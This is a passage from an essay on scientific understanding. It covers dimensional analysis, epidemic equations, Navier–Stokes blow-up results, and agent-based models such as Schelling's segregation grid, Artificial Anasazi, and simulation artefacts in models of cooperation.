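which has the solution S = S(0)e^(−R₀R/N), where S(0) is the number susceptible at the start. When the outbreak is over nobody is infected, so everyone who is no longer susceptible has recovered. If almost everyone was susceptible at first, the fraction z who ever catch the disease satisfies

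1 − z = e^(−R₀z)

This equation can't be solved for z using ordinary functions, but a pocket calculator is enough to find the value. Putting a guess of 0.9 into the right-hand side gives a z of 0.895, putting that back in gives 0.893, and further repeats leave it there. About 89 per cent of the population therefore catch the disease. This is well above the 60 per cent threshold because 23 per cent of people are infected when the outbreak reaches the threshold, and they go on infecting others while the number of infected people falls.

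Dimensions explain why the final fraction depends on β and γ only through their ratio. Counting in weeks instead of days multiplies both rates by seven, but it can't change the fraction of a town that falls ill. A disease that spreads and clears up twice as fast therefore infects the same 89 per cent, although its early doubling time is half as long.

These results all assume an evenly mixed population, so they may be far off for a real town. But they let a modeller see what each assumption contributes.

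### Intelligibility and dimensional explanation

In *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, the philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2005) make this sort of insight central to science. They call a theory intelligible if scientists can recognise its characteristic consequences, at least roughly, without an exact calculation. The epidemic equations easily meet this criterion, because an epidemiologist can see that shortening the infectious period will make an outbreak smaller, and usually has a fair idea by how much.

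Intelligibility in this sense depends on whether a theory has qualities that suit the skills of the scientists who use it, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*. Someone who cannot read calculus cannot understand the SIR equations. Experienced players of the Game of Life recognise many small patterns and know what will become of them, so rule-based simulations can be intelligible too. The criterion still suggests why equations so often are, since scientists spend years learning to read them.

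Lange argues that dimensional analysis can explain a result, although a sceptic could say that Newton's laws explain the pendulum's period and the dimensional argument only helps a forgetful student recover it. A planet in a circular orbit of radius r takes a time proportional to r^(3/2) to go round its star. Newton's laws of motion and gravity entail this, but they also contain details that make no difference to it. If gravity had been proportional to the square of each mass, instead of the mass itself, the exponent would still have been 3/2. Lange compares a derivation that includes such details to explaining that some salt dissolved because it was hexed and someone put it in water, when the hex made no difference. The dimensional argument uses only the length and time rows of the table, so it leaves out how gravity depends on mass.

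Lange also thinks that dimensional arguments explain similarities that look like coincidences when each case is derived separately. A pendulum's period, the time a stone takes to fall and the period of a wave on deep water are all proportional to the square root of a length divided by g. The three have little in common physically, and their derivations are different. But in each case g is the only quantity whose units include time, and there is one length available to cancel the length in g. The same reasoning also explains differences. The period of a weight bobbing on a spring depends on its mass and not on g, because the units of the spring's stiffness include mass, and there is no length to cancel the length in g.

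This probably does not make the underlying laws dispensable. The pendulum's list has one entry for mass, but mass has two roles in Newton's theory: it determines how hard gravity pulls on the weight and how strongly the weight resists being moved. If these were two different quantities, both measured in kilograms, their ratio would have no units and the period could depend on it. Physicists can enter a single m because experiments have found that the two always agree. The dimensional argument shows which part of the physics matters for the result, as Lange says, but it relies on some of that physics to choose which quantities to list.

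A dispute from 1915 shows how much physical information the choice of dimensions can contain. Lord Rayleigh used dimensional analysis to find how fast a hot body loses heat to a stream of cooler fluid. He gave heat and temperature their own dimensions, and found that the loss depends on the speed of the stream and the fluid's heat capacity only through their product. Dimitri Riabouchinsky pointed out that heat and temperature are both forms of energy. Treating them that way leaves fewer dimensions and more dimensionless numbers, so Rayleigh's result no longer follows. Knowing more about the nature of heat seemed to have made the answer worse. Lange's solution is that Rayleigh had also used the fact that, in this problem, heat and mechanical energy do not turn into each other. The conversion rate between them is therefore irrelevant, and heat can have its own unit.

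Pexton, in *How dimensional analysis can explain*, puts less weight on unification and argues that dimensional arguments explain because they answer what-if questions. This account fits the blast and the epidemic better than Lange's does, since we can learn what doubling a bomb's energy would do without comparing the bomb with anything else. It also connects dimensional analysis with Beisbart's definition of opacity, since users of a long simulation usually lack, among other things, the ability to answer what-if questions.

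### One constant and billions of weights

Named quantities have another advantage, which the physicists Hansen and Succi (2026), in an article also titled *A new kind of science*, illustrate with gravity. Newton's law contains a single number that experiments have to supply:

G = Fr²/(m₁m₂)

In Newton's law of gravitation, F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, and r is the distance between them. The law has one constant, G, which is about 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ newton metres squared per kilogram squared whether the bodies are billiard balls or the Earth and the Moon. Large language models, by contrast, are neural networks with up to hundreds of billions of weights, or connection strengths. Hansen and Succi propose measuring a model's efficiency by dividing the number of data points it fits by the number of parameters it needs. Newton's law scores very high, and many neural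 networks score below one. Physicists have long distrusted models with many adjustable parameters. Hansen and Succi retell the story of Enrico Fermi dismissing a five-parameter theory of Freeman Dyson's by quoting John von Neumann's joke that four parameters are enough to fit an elephant and a fifth will move its trunk.

The gravitational constant, G, is also informative because it has a meaning outside any single data set. Its small number of parameters can't be the whole reason, since Conway's Game of Life has no fitted parameters and it is still hard to see what it will do. Laboratories can measure G in different ways and compare their results. Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down* reports a value, published in 2026, that is significantly smaller than some earlier ones. Historically, such disagreements have been in about the fourth digit, and physicists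 can work on resolving them because everyone is trying to measure the same thing. An individual weight in a neural network rarely has this kind of independent meaning. If engineers train the same network twice from different random starting values, they generally get different weights, and neither set is the correct one.

Hansen and Succi describe a case in which computation helped show which quantities needed names. Hansen and other colleagues had worked out, entirely on paper, a theory of how two fluids flow together through porous rock. The theory lacked a necessary quantity, which they call the co-moving velocity. The team noticed this only when they ran computations, and they then replaced the equations.

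### Equations that hide their consequences

The Navier–Stokes equations have described the motion of fluids since the nineteenth century, and every symbol in them stands for something measurable. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main one is

ρ(∂u/∂t + u·∇u) = −∇p + μ∇²u + f

The left side of the Navier–Stokes equation is the density ρ multiplied by the acceleration of a small piece of fluid moving at velocity u. The right side adds up the forces on that piece from differences in pressure p, from internal friction, which depends on the viscosity μ, and from outside, f. Each term is a force per unit volume, and a student can learn to read the equation in an afternoon.

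But for well over a century nobody knew whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could, according to these equations, reach infinite speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call blow-up. Dimensional analysis shows why the question is hard. In a whirl of width ℓ and speed u, the term that can concentrate the motion is roughly ρu²/ℓ, and the viscous term that smooths it out is roughly μu/ℓ². Their ratio is ρuℓ/μ, the Reynolds number. If the whirl shrinks to half its width, the viscous term becomes relatively stronger unless the speed at least doubles. The whirl's energy is about ρu²ℓ³, so a fixed amount of energy would allow the speed to rise by a factor of 2.8. Conservation of energy therefore doesn't rule out blow-up, but this doesn't show that blow-up happens.

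Quanta Magazine reports that in the autumn of 2026 the AI company OpenAI announced a proof of blow-up for the Navier–Stokes equations, within hours of a related announcement by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge. OpenAI's computer-checked proof covers a fluid under a smooth outside force. In November, Tao (2026) noted in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy use of AI, had also proved blow-up with no outside force. With Matei Coiculescu, they had done the same for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity.

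In a post about the September work on the Euler equations with an outside force, Tao describes a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Nobody could have guessed it from looking at the equations. It adds small, localised ripples to an existing flow, and the larger motion amplifies them exponentially until they take over just before the blow-up. It then adds finer ripples to those, and so on, and the small ripples hardly affect the large ones.

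This history is a serious but limited objection to the idea that people understand an equation because they know what its symbols mean. Cook points out in *Navier-Stokes in the news* that people have solved the equations numerically for decades, and that the theoretical properties at issue matter little in practice. Real water consists of molecules, so the equations would stop applying before any speed became infinite. Engineers can understand the flow in a pipe very well without knowing whether some extraordinary flow blows up. The equations are intelligible in many ordinary situations, even though their users could not see what follows in an extreme one.

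Having an exact solution might seem to remove the difficulty, but Fillion and Bangu (2015), in *Numerical Methods, Complexity, and Epistemic Hierarchies*, deny that it generally leaves people better informed. They imagine that Fred and Ginger solve the same problem exactly. Fred writes the answer as

x(√(x + 1) − √x)

and Ginger writes it as

x/(√(x + 1) + √x)

Fred's and Ginger's formulas are the same function. But if both work to six digits and set x to 500, Fred gets 11.1500 and Ginger gets the right answer, 11.1748. Fred lost most of the accurate digits by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, 22.3830 and 22.3607. Fillion and Bangu conclude that people with an exact solution still need to study errors, just as they would with an approximate one. Other exact solutions are infinite sums that converge too slowly to be useful. Exact methods can also be impractically long. The method that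 introductory courses teach for finding the determinant of a matrix, a number used in solving sets of equations, takes about 500 million operations for a 12-by-12 matrix, while a better one takes about 1,700.

Fillion and Bangu's examples mostly concern calculating numbers from a formula, and they show that an exact formula doesn't guarantee accurate results. They cast less doubt on what people learn from a formula's form. When x is large, the two square roots in Ginger's version are almost equal, so the answer must be close to √x/2, which is 11.18 for x = 500. Fred's version is just as exact, but this is much harder to see from it. People get the insight from a readable form, which approximate formulas often have too.

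### Simulations with and without units

Nothing prevents modellers from giving units to a rule-based simulation. In the person-by-person epidemic, let the infection radius be r metres, the density of people n per cubic metre, the chance of infection p per step and the length of a step Δt days. The number of people within reach of an infected person is then about (4/3)πr³n, which has no units. If people mix well and few are infected yet, each infected person causes about p times that number of new infections per step, so

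β ≈ (4/3)πr³np/Δt

This answers a question that the super-scientist Susan could not answer by checking a run. If the infection radius were a tenth smaller, β would fall by 27 per cent, because 0.9 cubed is 0.73. For measles, R₀ would drop from 12.9 to about 9.4, and nearly everyone would still be infected. For seasonal influenza, it would drop from 1.3 to 0.95, and there would be no epidemic. The estimate fails if people barely move, in which case somebody has to run the simulation. But a modeller who has made the estimate knows what to expect from the run, and will look for a reason if the result is very different.

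The Game of Life has no units, and adding them wouldn't allow dimensional analysis to predict its behaviour. If each cell were a millimetre wide and each step lasted a second, the cell's width and the step's duration would join the list of quantities to be analysed. Any length could then be divided by the cell's width, and any time by the step's duration, to give a dimensionless number, and the pi theorem doesn't restrict how such numbers are related. A pendulum's period has to vary as the square root of its length because no other quantity on its list provides a length to compare it with. In the Game of Life, a row of five cells can be compared with the width of a single cell, and no rule of proportion relates what happens to that row to what happens to a row of six.

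Step-by-step solutions of equations also have a step length, but people can remove its influence by shortening the steps until the answer settles, as it did in the measles town. Nobody can run the Game of Life with half a step, however. In some cellular automata, the cell size stops mattering over large distances and dimensionless numbers such as the Reynolds number become useful again, but this has to be shown for each automaton.

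A model without units is also harder to compare with the world. Doctors can estimate γ by timing how long patients stay infectious, without fitting the model to an epidemic curve. If the model then doesn't match the curve, that counts against the model. If a cellular automaton of a forest fire burns out after 40 steps, nobody can compare that with a real fire until someone decides how many minutes a step lasts. If a modeller chooses the number of minutes so that the simulated fire lasts as long as a real one, that match can't test the model, and the modeller needs another fire to do so.

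## Explaining a phenomenon by simulating it from rules

A model without units can still show how a pattern might come about, which is often what social scientists want to know. They can see that the groups in a city live apart, or that a few people own most of the wealth, and they suspect that this resulted from many separate decisions by people who did not intend it. Epstein (2006), in *Agent-Based Computational Models and Generative Social Science*, argues that nobody has explained how a social pattern emerges until somebody has produced it from the behaviour of interacting individuals.

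### Growing a pattern

In the basic experiment, a modeller places a population of differing individuals in a suitable environment, gives them rules for dealing with their surroundings and neighbours, and lets them interact without central control. If the pattern to be explained appears, the modeller has "grown" it. A generative explanation shows how a pattern arises by growing it in this way. The article, which first appeared in 1999, has the motto "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence."

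Under the motto, growing a pattern is necessary but not sufficient for explaining it. Epstein calls rules that produce a pattern a candidate explanation, and accepts that it may be a weak one. One example is a fern that the mathematician Michael Barnsley drew by repeating a few geometric rules. The picture closely resembles a black spleenwort, but the rules fill in the tip first, then some outer branches, then a piece of root, then more of the tip, which is not how any plant grows.

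Even the claim of necessity applies only to how patterns form. Game theorists can often prove that an arrangement is a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. This may explain why the arrangement lasts, but not how people arrived at it. Taken strictly, though, the motto would also mean that the SIR equations cannot explain why an outbreak grows and then fades, because they contain no individuals. That seems too strict, since the equations show which ratio determines whether the outbreak grows or fades. Epstein suggests, however, that some equation-based models might count as generative.

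Epstein also argues that growing a pattern is a form of deduction. For any program and input, logicians can construct a sentence that is logically valid exactly when the program halts. A run that uses random numbers is still a deduction, because a computer normally produces them by a fixed procedure. But not every deduction grows a pattern. A mathematician can prove that an equilibrium exists by deriving a contradiction from its absence, without finding the equilibrium or any way to reach it. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich reply that calling a run a deduction neglects the difference between a derivation that people can follow and one that only a computer can carry out.

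### Segregation on sixteen squares

The economist Thomas Schelling published the best-known generative explanation in 1971, and did the early experiments without a computer. The model has two groups of people on a grid and a single rule. In the version here, people are content if at least a third of their neighbours on the eight surrounding squares belong to their own group. Anyone who is not content moves to a randomly chosen empty square where they would be content. A person with no neighbours stays put, as in the version that *Venues and segregation* describes.

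Sixteen squares are enough to show what can happen. A and B are the two groups, and a dot is an empty square:

```
full board    two leave    after 2 moves    after 6 moves

A B A B       A B A B      . B A .          B B A A
B A B A       B . . A      B B A A          B B A A
A B A B       A B A B      A B A B          . B A A
B A B A       B A B A      B A B A          B B . A
```

On the full board everyone is content. People in the middle have four neighbours of their own type out of eight, those along the sides have two out of five, and those in the corners have one out of three. Then an A and a B leave the middle of the second row. The A in the top left corner loses its only A neighbour, and the A two squares below it now has one A among its four neighbours. The same happens to two Bs on the right, so the two departures give four people a reason to move.

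Suppose the A in the top left corner takes the right-hand gap, and the B in the top right corner takes the left-hand one. The A at the left end of the third row now has four B neighbours out of five, so it moves to the empty top right corner, the only place that suits it. The B at the other end of that row moves to the top left corner. This leaves an A and a B in the bottom row with one like neighbour in four each, so they move too. After these six moves everyone is content again, but the board has split in two. The average share of like neighbours has risen from 41 per cent on the full board to 81 per cent. Half the residents have no neighbours from the other group, although nobody needed more than a third of their neighbours to be like themselves.

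Segregation was not inevitable. If each of the two corner residents had moved to the nearer gap, the chequered pattern would have returned, except for two empty corners, and nobody would have moved again. On a large board with many gaps, moves are very unlikely to restore the pattern this way.

Schelling's model explains why it is a mistake to infer from a segregated city that its residents want to live apart. It can't show how any particular city became segregated, because landlords who turn people away, or large differences in income, could produce much the same pattern.

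*Aging effects in Schelling segregation model* also reports simulations at other thresholds. The groups stay mixed once people accept neighbourhoods where three-quarters of the residents differ from them. If people accept very few unlike neighbours, hardly anyone can find a suitable place, and people stop moving even though most are dissatisfied. Segregation develops between these extremes. These results begin to answer the question of what would happen if people were more or less tolerant, but obtaining them took many runs.

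### Clusters and surface tension

In 2006 Dejan Vinković and Alan Kirman found a way to understand some of Schelling's results without following each move. They replaced a resident's satisfaction with the physicist's notion of energy, which is low for a person surrounded by the same group and high for one with many unlike neighbours. In a large cluster, the high energy is all at the border, as it is at the surface of a drop of water, and shortening the border reduces it. Physicists call the resulting force surface tension.

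On a grid where each person has eight neighbours, someone on a long straight border has five like neighbours, while someone at the corner of a square cluster has three. If everyone wants at least half their neighbours to be like them, the people at the corners leave and those on the straight sides stay. Small clusters, which are mostly corner and edge, therefore tend to dissolve. Vinković and Kirman found that clusters can merge and grow very large, like drops of liquid, if people also move when they gain nothing by it. If people move only to improve their situation, the clusters stop changing while they are still small.

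Their account helps make the model intelligible, because anyone who knows how droplets behave can now guess what the clusters will do. Clark and Fossett (2008), in *Understanding the social context of the Schelling segregation model*, accept that the analogue adds something, but object that social scientists already had a mathematical basis for the model. They add that the analogue doesn't address the social dynamics, which earlier simulations had helped to clarify. This seems fair, because surface tension explains why people with given preferences form large clusters, but not why they have those preferences or whether real households are free to act on them.

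### Five centuries in Long House Valley

Unlike Schelling's grid, which represents no particular city, Artificial Anasazi simulates a real valley in north-eastern Arizona. Ancestral Pueblo farmers, whom archaeologists long called the Anasazi, lived there until they left in about 1300. Archaeologists have long debated whether the environment alone drove them out.

The best-known version is in *Population growth and collapse in a multiagent model of the Kayenta Anasazi*, published by Axtell, Epstein and colleagues in 2002. They used tree rings, pollen and sediments to estimate how much maize each hectare of the 96-square-kilometre valley could have produced each year. An archaeological survey supplied the number and location of the households that had lived there. They drew on studies of later Pueblo communities and other subsistence farmers to work out how the simulated households might behave.

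Each simulated household has five members, each of whom needs 160 kilograms of maize per year, and can store two years' supply. Every spring, it adds its stored grain to the harvest it expects based on the previous year's. If the total is too small, it looks for unused land that could feed it and takes the nearest. It then settles close to the new field, on poorer ground and as near to water as it can. If it finds no suitable field, it leaves the valley. Households also split when a daughter marries, and die out after a certain number of years.

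An earlier version produced far too many people, and changes to the households' characteristics made the population collapse too soon. Axtell and colleagues therefore let households differ in how long they lasted, when they stopped having children and how readily they split. This added six adjustable numbers to the two for the size and variability of the harvest. They then searched for the settings that brought the simulated population closest to the archaeological record.

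The best run follows the record well. It has too few households in the first two centuries and somewhat too many just after 1100, but it reproduces the main rise and fall in their number, the clustering of settlements along the edges of the farming zones and a gradual move northwards. After 1300, when the real valley was empty, the simulated valley still had a reduced population living in small settlements in the north.

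Axtell and colleagues treat this failure as evidence. If the land could still have fed some of the people, something else must have led those people to leave, and the number of simulated people who remain roughly indicates how strong the other influences were. Disease might have made hunger worse, or the community might have become too small to keep up its institutions. But the argument depends on how accurate the estimate of the late harvests is. Epstein acknowledges that, in general, a failed run doesn't show which of a model's assumptions is wrong.

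Janssen (2009), in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi*, rebuilt the model, which modellers do not always manage with published simulations, and examined why it fits the record. Janssen also made a much simpler estimate, with no families or decisions, that sets the number of households each year to the number the land can support. It fits the record nearly as well. The agents' behaviour improved the fit only modestly, and the fit depended mainly on two settings that control how many households the valley can feed.

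A short calculation with the values in *Understanding Artificial Anasazi* suggests why the two settings matter so much. In an ordinary year, a hectare of average quality in the north of the valley yields 821 kilograms, and a household needs 800. With the default settings, about 60 per cent of plots there can feed a household. Janssen's calibrated settings multiply every yield by 0.56 and raise the standard deviation of plot quality from 10 to 40 per cent. If quality follows a bell curve, only about 3 per cent of plots are then good enough in an ordinary year. The share rises to about 27 per cent in a very wet year and falls to one in 2,000 in a severe drought. The reconstructed climate therefore has a very strong effect on the population, whatever rules the households follow.

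Janssen's calibration also gives every household the same maximum age, which casts doubt on Axtell and colleagues' claim that differences among households were crucial to the fit. The calibration does support their broader view that the environment shaped the population until about 1300. But a count of usable plots seems to provide most of the explanation, and simulating individual households added little.

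### Many rules for one history

A how-possibly explanation describes how something could have come about, without showing that it did come about that way. In *The Explanatory Potential of Artificial Societies* (2009), Grüne-Yanoff argued that simulations like Artificial Anasazi can offer at most this kind of explanation. Grüne-Yanoff compares them with simulations of car crashes, which do explain why a windscreen broke in a certain place. Engineers measure the properties of the car's parts and apply laws of motion that physicists have tested thoroughly. There is no comparable evidence that Artificial Anasazi's rules for the households of Long House Valley are right.

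Nobody can observe the original farmers, and present-day small farming societies differ widely in how they share and cooperate. Epstein suggested using psychological experiments to choose between rival sets of rules, but Grüne-Yanoff doubts that the results would carry over. The simulated households follow the same rules while they colonise an empty valley, fill it, begin to struggle and finally face disaster, but people might behave differently in each situation. Experiments that covered all of these situations would make the simulation redundant.

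The doubt about evidence is convincing, but the objection about redundancy is less convincing. An experimenter who knew how every household would respond to a bad harvest would still have to work out how hundreds of households would affect one another over five centuries. Epstein makes this point about Schelling's model, where knowing the individual rule completely doesn't reveal the pattern.

Grüne-Yanoff also objects that a flexible simulation can supply thousands of possible explanations of an event, which is not much better than having none. Two or three are useful because investigators can try to decide between them. The paper wrongly treats one of its examples, a version with individuals of different ages, as a result that Axtell and colleagues had already obtained, when they had only proposed it. (The Computational Model Library's *Artificial Long House Valley* is a later model of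 this type.) But their results do illustrate the problem. They measured the misfit by the sum of the yearly errors, the sum of the squared errors and the largest error. The best settings differed, with a maximum household age of 32, 39 or 34, but the population curves were very similar.

Grüne-Yanoff does value such simulations for offering a possible functional analysis, which breaks down what a system does into simpler tasks without identifying the causes that perform them. An early simulation of the atmosphere, for example, gave realistic winds for about four weeks and then became unstable. The modellers kept it stable by assuming that the air loses no kinetic energy, although friction in the real atmosphere turns some of it into heat. This false assumption still showed that something has to damp the instabilities. By this standard, the published versions of Artificial Anasazi fall short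 even of a possible explanation, because they leave out whatever emptied the valley. Adding a rule that each departing household draws others after it might correct the fit, but it would come close to building the result into the model.

One response to the abundance of possible rules is to search through them systematically. Epstein later proposed this as inverse generative social science, in which modellers start with the pattern and have a computer combine many possible building blocks into rules that produce it, instead of writing one set of rules and running it forwards. *Evolutionary model discovery of causal factors behind the socio-agricultural behavior* (2020) applies a similar method to the way the simulated Anasazi choose their fields. The study treats the original model's status as a single candidate as an advantage, because it gives the search a starting point. In the search,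 rules that favoured good land and the company of other households reproduced the population record better than the original rule, under which households took the nearest suitable plot.

A search like this partly answers the objection about numbers. If all the successful rules share a feature, investigators learn something even from a very long list. But the computer can only combine the building blocks that people give it, and the search requires data that distinguish the rules. Janssen's result suggests that the population curve distinguishes them poorly, since a model with no household rules fits it nearly as well. The locations of the settlements may be a better test.

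### Finding out when a result holds

Šešelja (2022), in *What Kind of Explanations Do We Get from Agent-Based Models*, divides how-possibly explanations by what people know about the conditions behind them. Sometimes modellers know the conditions under which one thing would cause another, even if they don't know whether any real case meets them. With a new and very simplified model, they often don't know even the conditions, and Šešelja calls such an explanation epistemically opaque. Humphreys uses the term in a different sense. In Šešelja's sense, modellers could check every step on the sixteen squares and still not know what sort of city the result applies to.

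Šešelja's main example is the philosopher Kevin Zollman's model of scientists choosing between two rival theories. Each scientist works on the theory that seems better, and learns from their own results and those of their contacts. Surprisingly, a community where everyone hears from everyone else can do worse than one where each scientist hears from only two others. This is because a few misleading early results reach everyone at once, so the whole community may give up the better theory too soon.

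At first this showed only that too much communication could be harmful in some circumstances. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues then varied the settings and found that the effect occurs in only a small part of the range, where the two theories are almost equally successful, the community is small and each round of research yields little data. Zollman had also found that the effect reverses if the scientists start with very firm opinions. The result applies to difficult research by small groups and does not support a general argument against sharing data.

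Šešelja asks modellers to vary a model's settings and assumptions, and also to compare its rules, starting values and results with evidence about the real system. The more of this comparison they do, the closer they come to explaining what actually happened. This makes the dispute over Artificial Anasazi less stark. The model's harvest estimates rest on detailed evidence about the valley, but the evidence for its household rules is indirect. It can therefore be a fairly good explanation of how drought limited the population and a weak one of how families made their decisions.

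### The feeling of having understood

Artificial Anasazi shows its simulated settlements beside the real ones on a moving map. A viewer who watches the villages grow, drift north and shrink can easily feel that they understand what happened. Kuorikoski (2009), in *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding*, warns against confusing this feeling with understanding, and a 2011 book chapter develops the argument. On this view, philosophers should judge a simulation by explicit criteria for what makes an explanation relevant, and stop appealing to how enlightening it feels.

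There is evidence that the feeling of understanding is unreliable. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and colleagues, who asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks. After trying to write out how the devices worked, people rated their understanding lower. The paper argues that scientists have the same weakness. Modellers could try a similar exercise with a simulation. Before running Artificial Anasazi with half the storage space for grain, they could write down what they expect to happen to the population in the next drought. If they can't, they have learned less from watching the moving map than they thought.

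Kuorikoski argues in the same paper for rethinking the role of a single human mind in science, where understanding is often collective, and doesn't conclude that simulations are useless for understanding. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, later tied understanding to the inferences that people can draw with a model's help. They might count a team that reliably answers what-if questions by running its simulation as understanding something that no member could work out alone. Beisbart's definition of opacity is stricter, at least for scientists who have just run their simulation for the first time.

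Nicole Saam, a sociologist, argued in 2017 that the answer depends on the type of simulation. Some social simulations work like thought experiments. These need not be opaque, and Saam hypothesised that they provide more understanding because they give well-founded answers to what-if questions. Others work like laboratory experiments, in which researchers change something and observe the result, and opacity is a persistent problem for these. Schelling's grid seems to belong with the thought experiments. A reader can follow the six moves and see why a lower threshold would have ended them sooner. If people wanted only a fifth of their neighbours to be like themselves, just the two corner residents would have moved. Artificial Anasazi, with its eight fitted numbers and centuries of weather, seems closer to a laboratory experiment. However, a model with few rules can still be opaque, as the Game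 of Life shows.

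## Errors that went unseen in rule-based simulations

Even a model with very few rules leaves its programmer with decisions to make. A theory of cooperation may state that successful behaviour spreads, but the programmer must also decide who changes first, what happens when two scores are equal and when to stop. Modellers tend to make these choices quickly and don't always report them. In each of three influential models of cooperation, other researchers later found that a published conclusion depended on such a choice. *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (Galan and Izquierdo, 2005) calls such results artefacts because they come from a choice the modeller thought arbitrary, or from the way the program works, rather than from the assumptions the model was meant to test.

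### Cooperation on a grid

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. If everyone in a large population is equally likely to meet everyone else, defectors take over. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May asked whether cooperators could survive if players met only their neighbours.

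Their model is a cellular automaton, which Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) rebuild step by step in *Spatial chaos in the Prisoner’s Dilemma*. Each cell holds one player, who plays against the eight surrounding players and against itself. A cooperator earns 1 from each cooperator it meets, a defector earns 1.85, and nobody earns anything from a defector. Then, all at the same moment, each player adopts the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. For most starting conditions, the share of cooperators settles at around 31.8 per cent, in clusters that grow, collide and break up.

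A single defector in a world of cooperators earns 14.8, while no cooperator earns more than 9, so all eight neighbours defect at the first step. The block of defectors grows again at the second step, but at the third, cooperators retake the middle cell of each side. Further steps produce an elaborate symmetrical pattern in which both strategies survive.

A year later Huberman and Glance, in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations*, objected that people in real societies seldom all act in step. They repeated the experiment on the same 99-by-99 grid, with one defector in the centre, but updated only one player at a time. Within about a hundred generations every player was defecting. The same happened from any starting grid with at least one defector.

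The payoffs help explain the difference. On a long straight border, each defector has three cooperating neighbours and earns 5.55, while the cooperators opposite earn 6. If everyone updates together, the front row of defectors starts to cooperate and the border moves forward by a row. If one defector changes alone, the defectors on either side of it gain a fourth cooperating neighbour and earn 7.4. No cooperator next to the player that changed earns more than 7, so if that player updates again before anything else changes, it goes back to defecting.

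Nowak, May and Sebastian Bonhoeffer replied to Huberman and Glance in 1994. According to Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, Huberman and Glance had tested only one value of the temptation, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, and the reply defended the benefit of neighbourhoods in various other settings. *Robustness and fragility*, the next chapter of the textbook by Izquierdo and colleagues, supports both sides. With a temptation of 1.85, cooperation disappears when players update one at a time, or even when only about 15 per cent of them update out of step with the rest. It also disappears if players don't play against themselves, and it falls from about 32 per cent to 3 per cent if they choose at random one time in twenty. But with a temptation of 1.3, more than half the players cooperate in the long run even when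 all of these changes are combined.

Neighbourhoods can protect cooperators, but the striking result at 1.85 depended on all players updating at the same time. Whether that matters depends on the case, since Huberman and Glance accept that seasons can synchronise breeding in some species. Roca and colleagues simulated many games, networks and copying rules and found that, contrary to the established view, whether neighbourhoods help cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma also depends on the rule players use to copy one another. Readers may be unable to tell whether results in other papers depend on the timing of updates, because, as *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* (2014) notes, authors often update cells at different times without mentioning it.

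### Donations between clones

Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, proposed a way for cooperation to arise without neighbours, memory or any hope of repayment. Each of 100 agents has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and a tolerance. The program pairs each agent with others at random, and the agent donates to a partner if their tags differ by no more than its tolerance. A donation lowers the giver's score by 0.1 and raises the recipient's by 1. After a set number of pairings, the program compares each agent with another chosen at random, and the one with the higher score leaves an offspring. Tags and tolerances occasionally mutate.

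With three pairings per generation, agents donated in 73.6 per cent of meetings. Riolo and colleagues concluded that donating to others with sufficiently similar tags can establish cooperation.

Edmonds and Hales (2003), in *Replication, Replication and Replication*, rebuilt the model from its published description. Their results matched the original almost exactly for three or more pairings, but with two pairings the donation rate was 42.6 per cent instead of 4.3. A second re-implementation also gave 42.6. The cause turned out to be ties. The article said that the agent with the higher score reproduces, and did not say what happens if the scores are equal. Edmonds and Hales tried three answers, and then changed other details of the model:

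| Version | Donation rate, 2 pairings (%) | Donation rate, 3 pairings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 4.3 | 73.6 |
| Ties settled at random | 42.6 | 73.7 |
| Current agent wins ties | 4.4 | 73.7 |
| Randomly drawn opponent wins ties | 49.6 | 73.7 |
| Tags must differ by strictly less than the tolerance | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tolerance fixed at zero, ties settled at random | 65.4 | 75.3 |
| Slight noise when a tag is copied, ties settled at random | 3.1 | 4.0 |

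The published figures match the version in which the current agent wins ties. The tie-breaking rule matters, for example, in a population where all the tags differ and nobody donates. Every score is zero, so every comparison is a tie. If the current agent always wins, each agent replaces itself. If the winner is chosen at random, some agents leave two offspring with identical tags, and these clones have to donate to each other because a tag difference of zero can never exceed an agent's tolerance.

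The last three rows of the table are stronger evidence against the original interpretation. If the rule requires a difference strictly less than the tolerance, an agent with zero tolerance can refuse even its own clone, and donation vanishes at every setting. If tolerance is fixed at zero, only exact clones can receive donations, yet with ties settled at random the donation rate rises from 42.6 to 65.4 per cent with two pairings, and slightly with three. Edmonds and Hales also counted donations between agents that were not clones and found almost none. They concluded that the model shows only that forced donation to identical agents can sustain cooperation, provided that groups of clones can copy themselves exactly.

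The biologists Roberts and Sherratt (2002) had already noticed part of this by thinking about the rules. In *Does similarity breed cooperation?*, they argued that if agents with identical tags could choose whether to donate, a similar tag would no longer reliably signal cooperation. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2002), in a reply with the same title, accepted that their agents have no such choice. The tie-breaking rule was much harder to spot by reasoning about the rules, because it appeared only in the program.

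Ties can matter on Nowak and May's grid too. If players don't play against themselves and the temptation is exactly 1.4, a defector with five cooperating neighbours earns 7, the same as a cooperator with seven. The long-run share of cooperators at 1.4 differs from the shares at both 1.3999 and 1.4001. *Robustness and fragility* explains that this jump is a real property of the model, but warns that in standard computer arithmetic, adding 1.4 five times does not give exactly 7. A program that added up the payoffs one by one could therefore miss the tie.

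### A norm that lasted a hundred generations

Robert Axelrod's 1986 model of social norms has 20 agents. An agent that defects gains 3 points, and each of the others loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, in which case the punisher loses 2 points and the defector loses 9. An agent's boldness determines how much risk of being seen it will accept, and its vengefulness is the probability that it will punish. After every four rounds, the more successful agents have more offspring.

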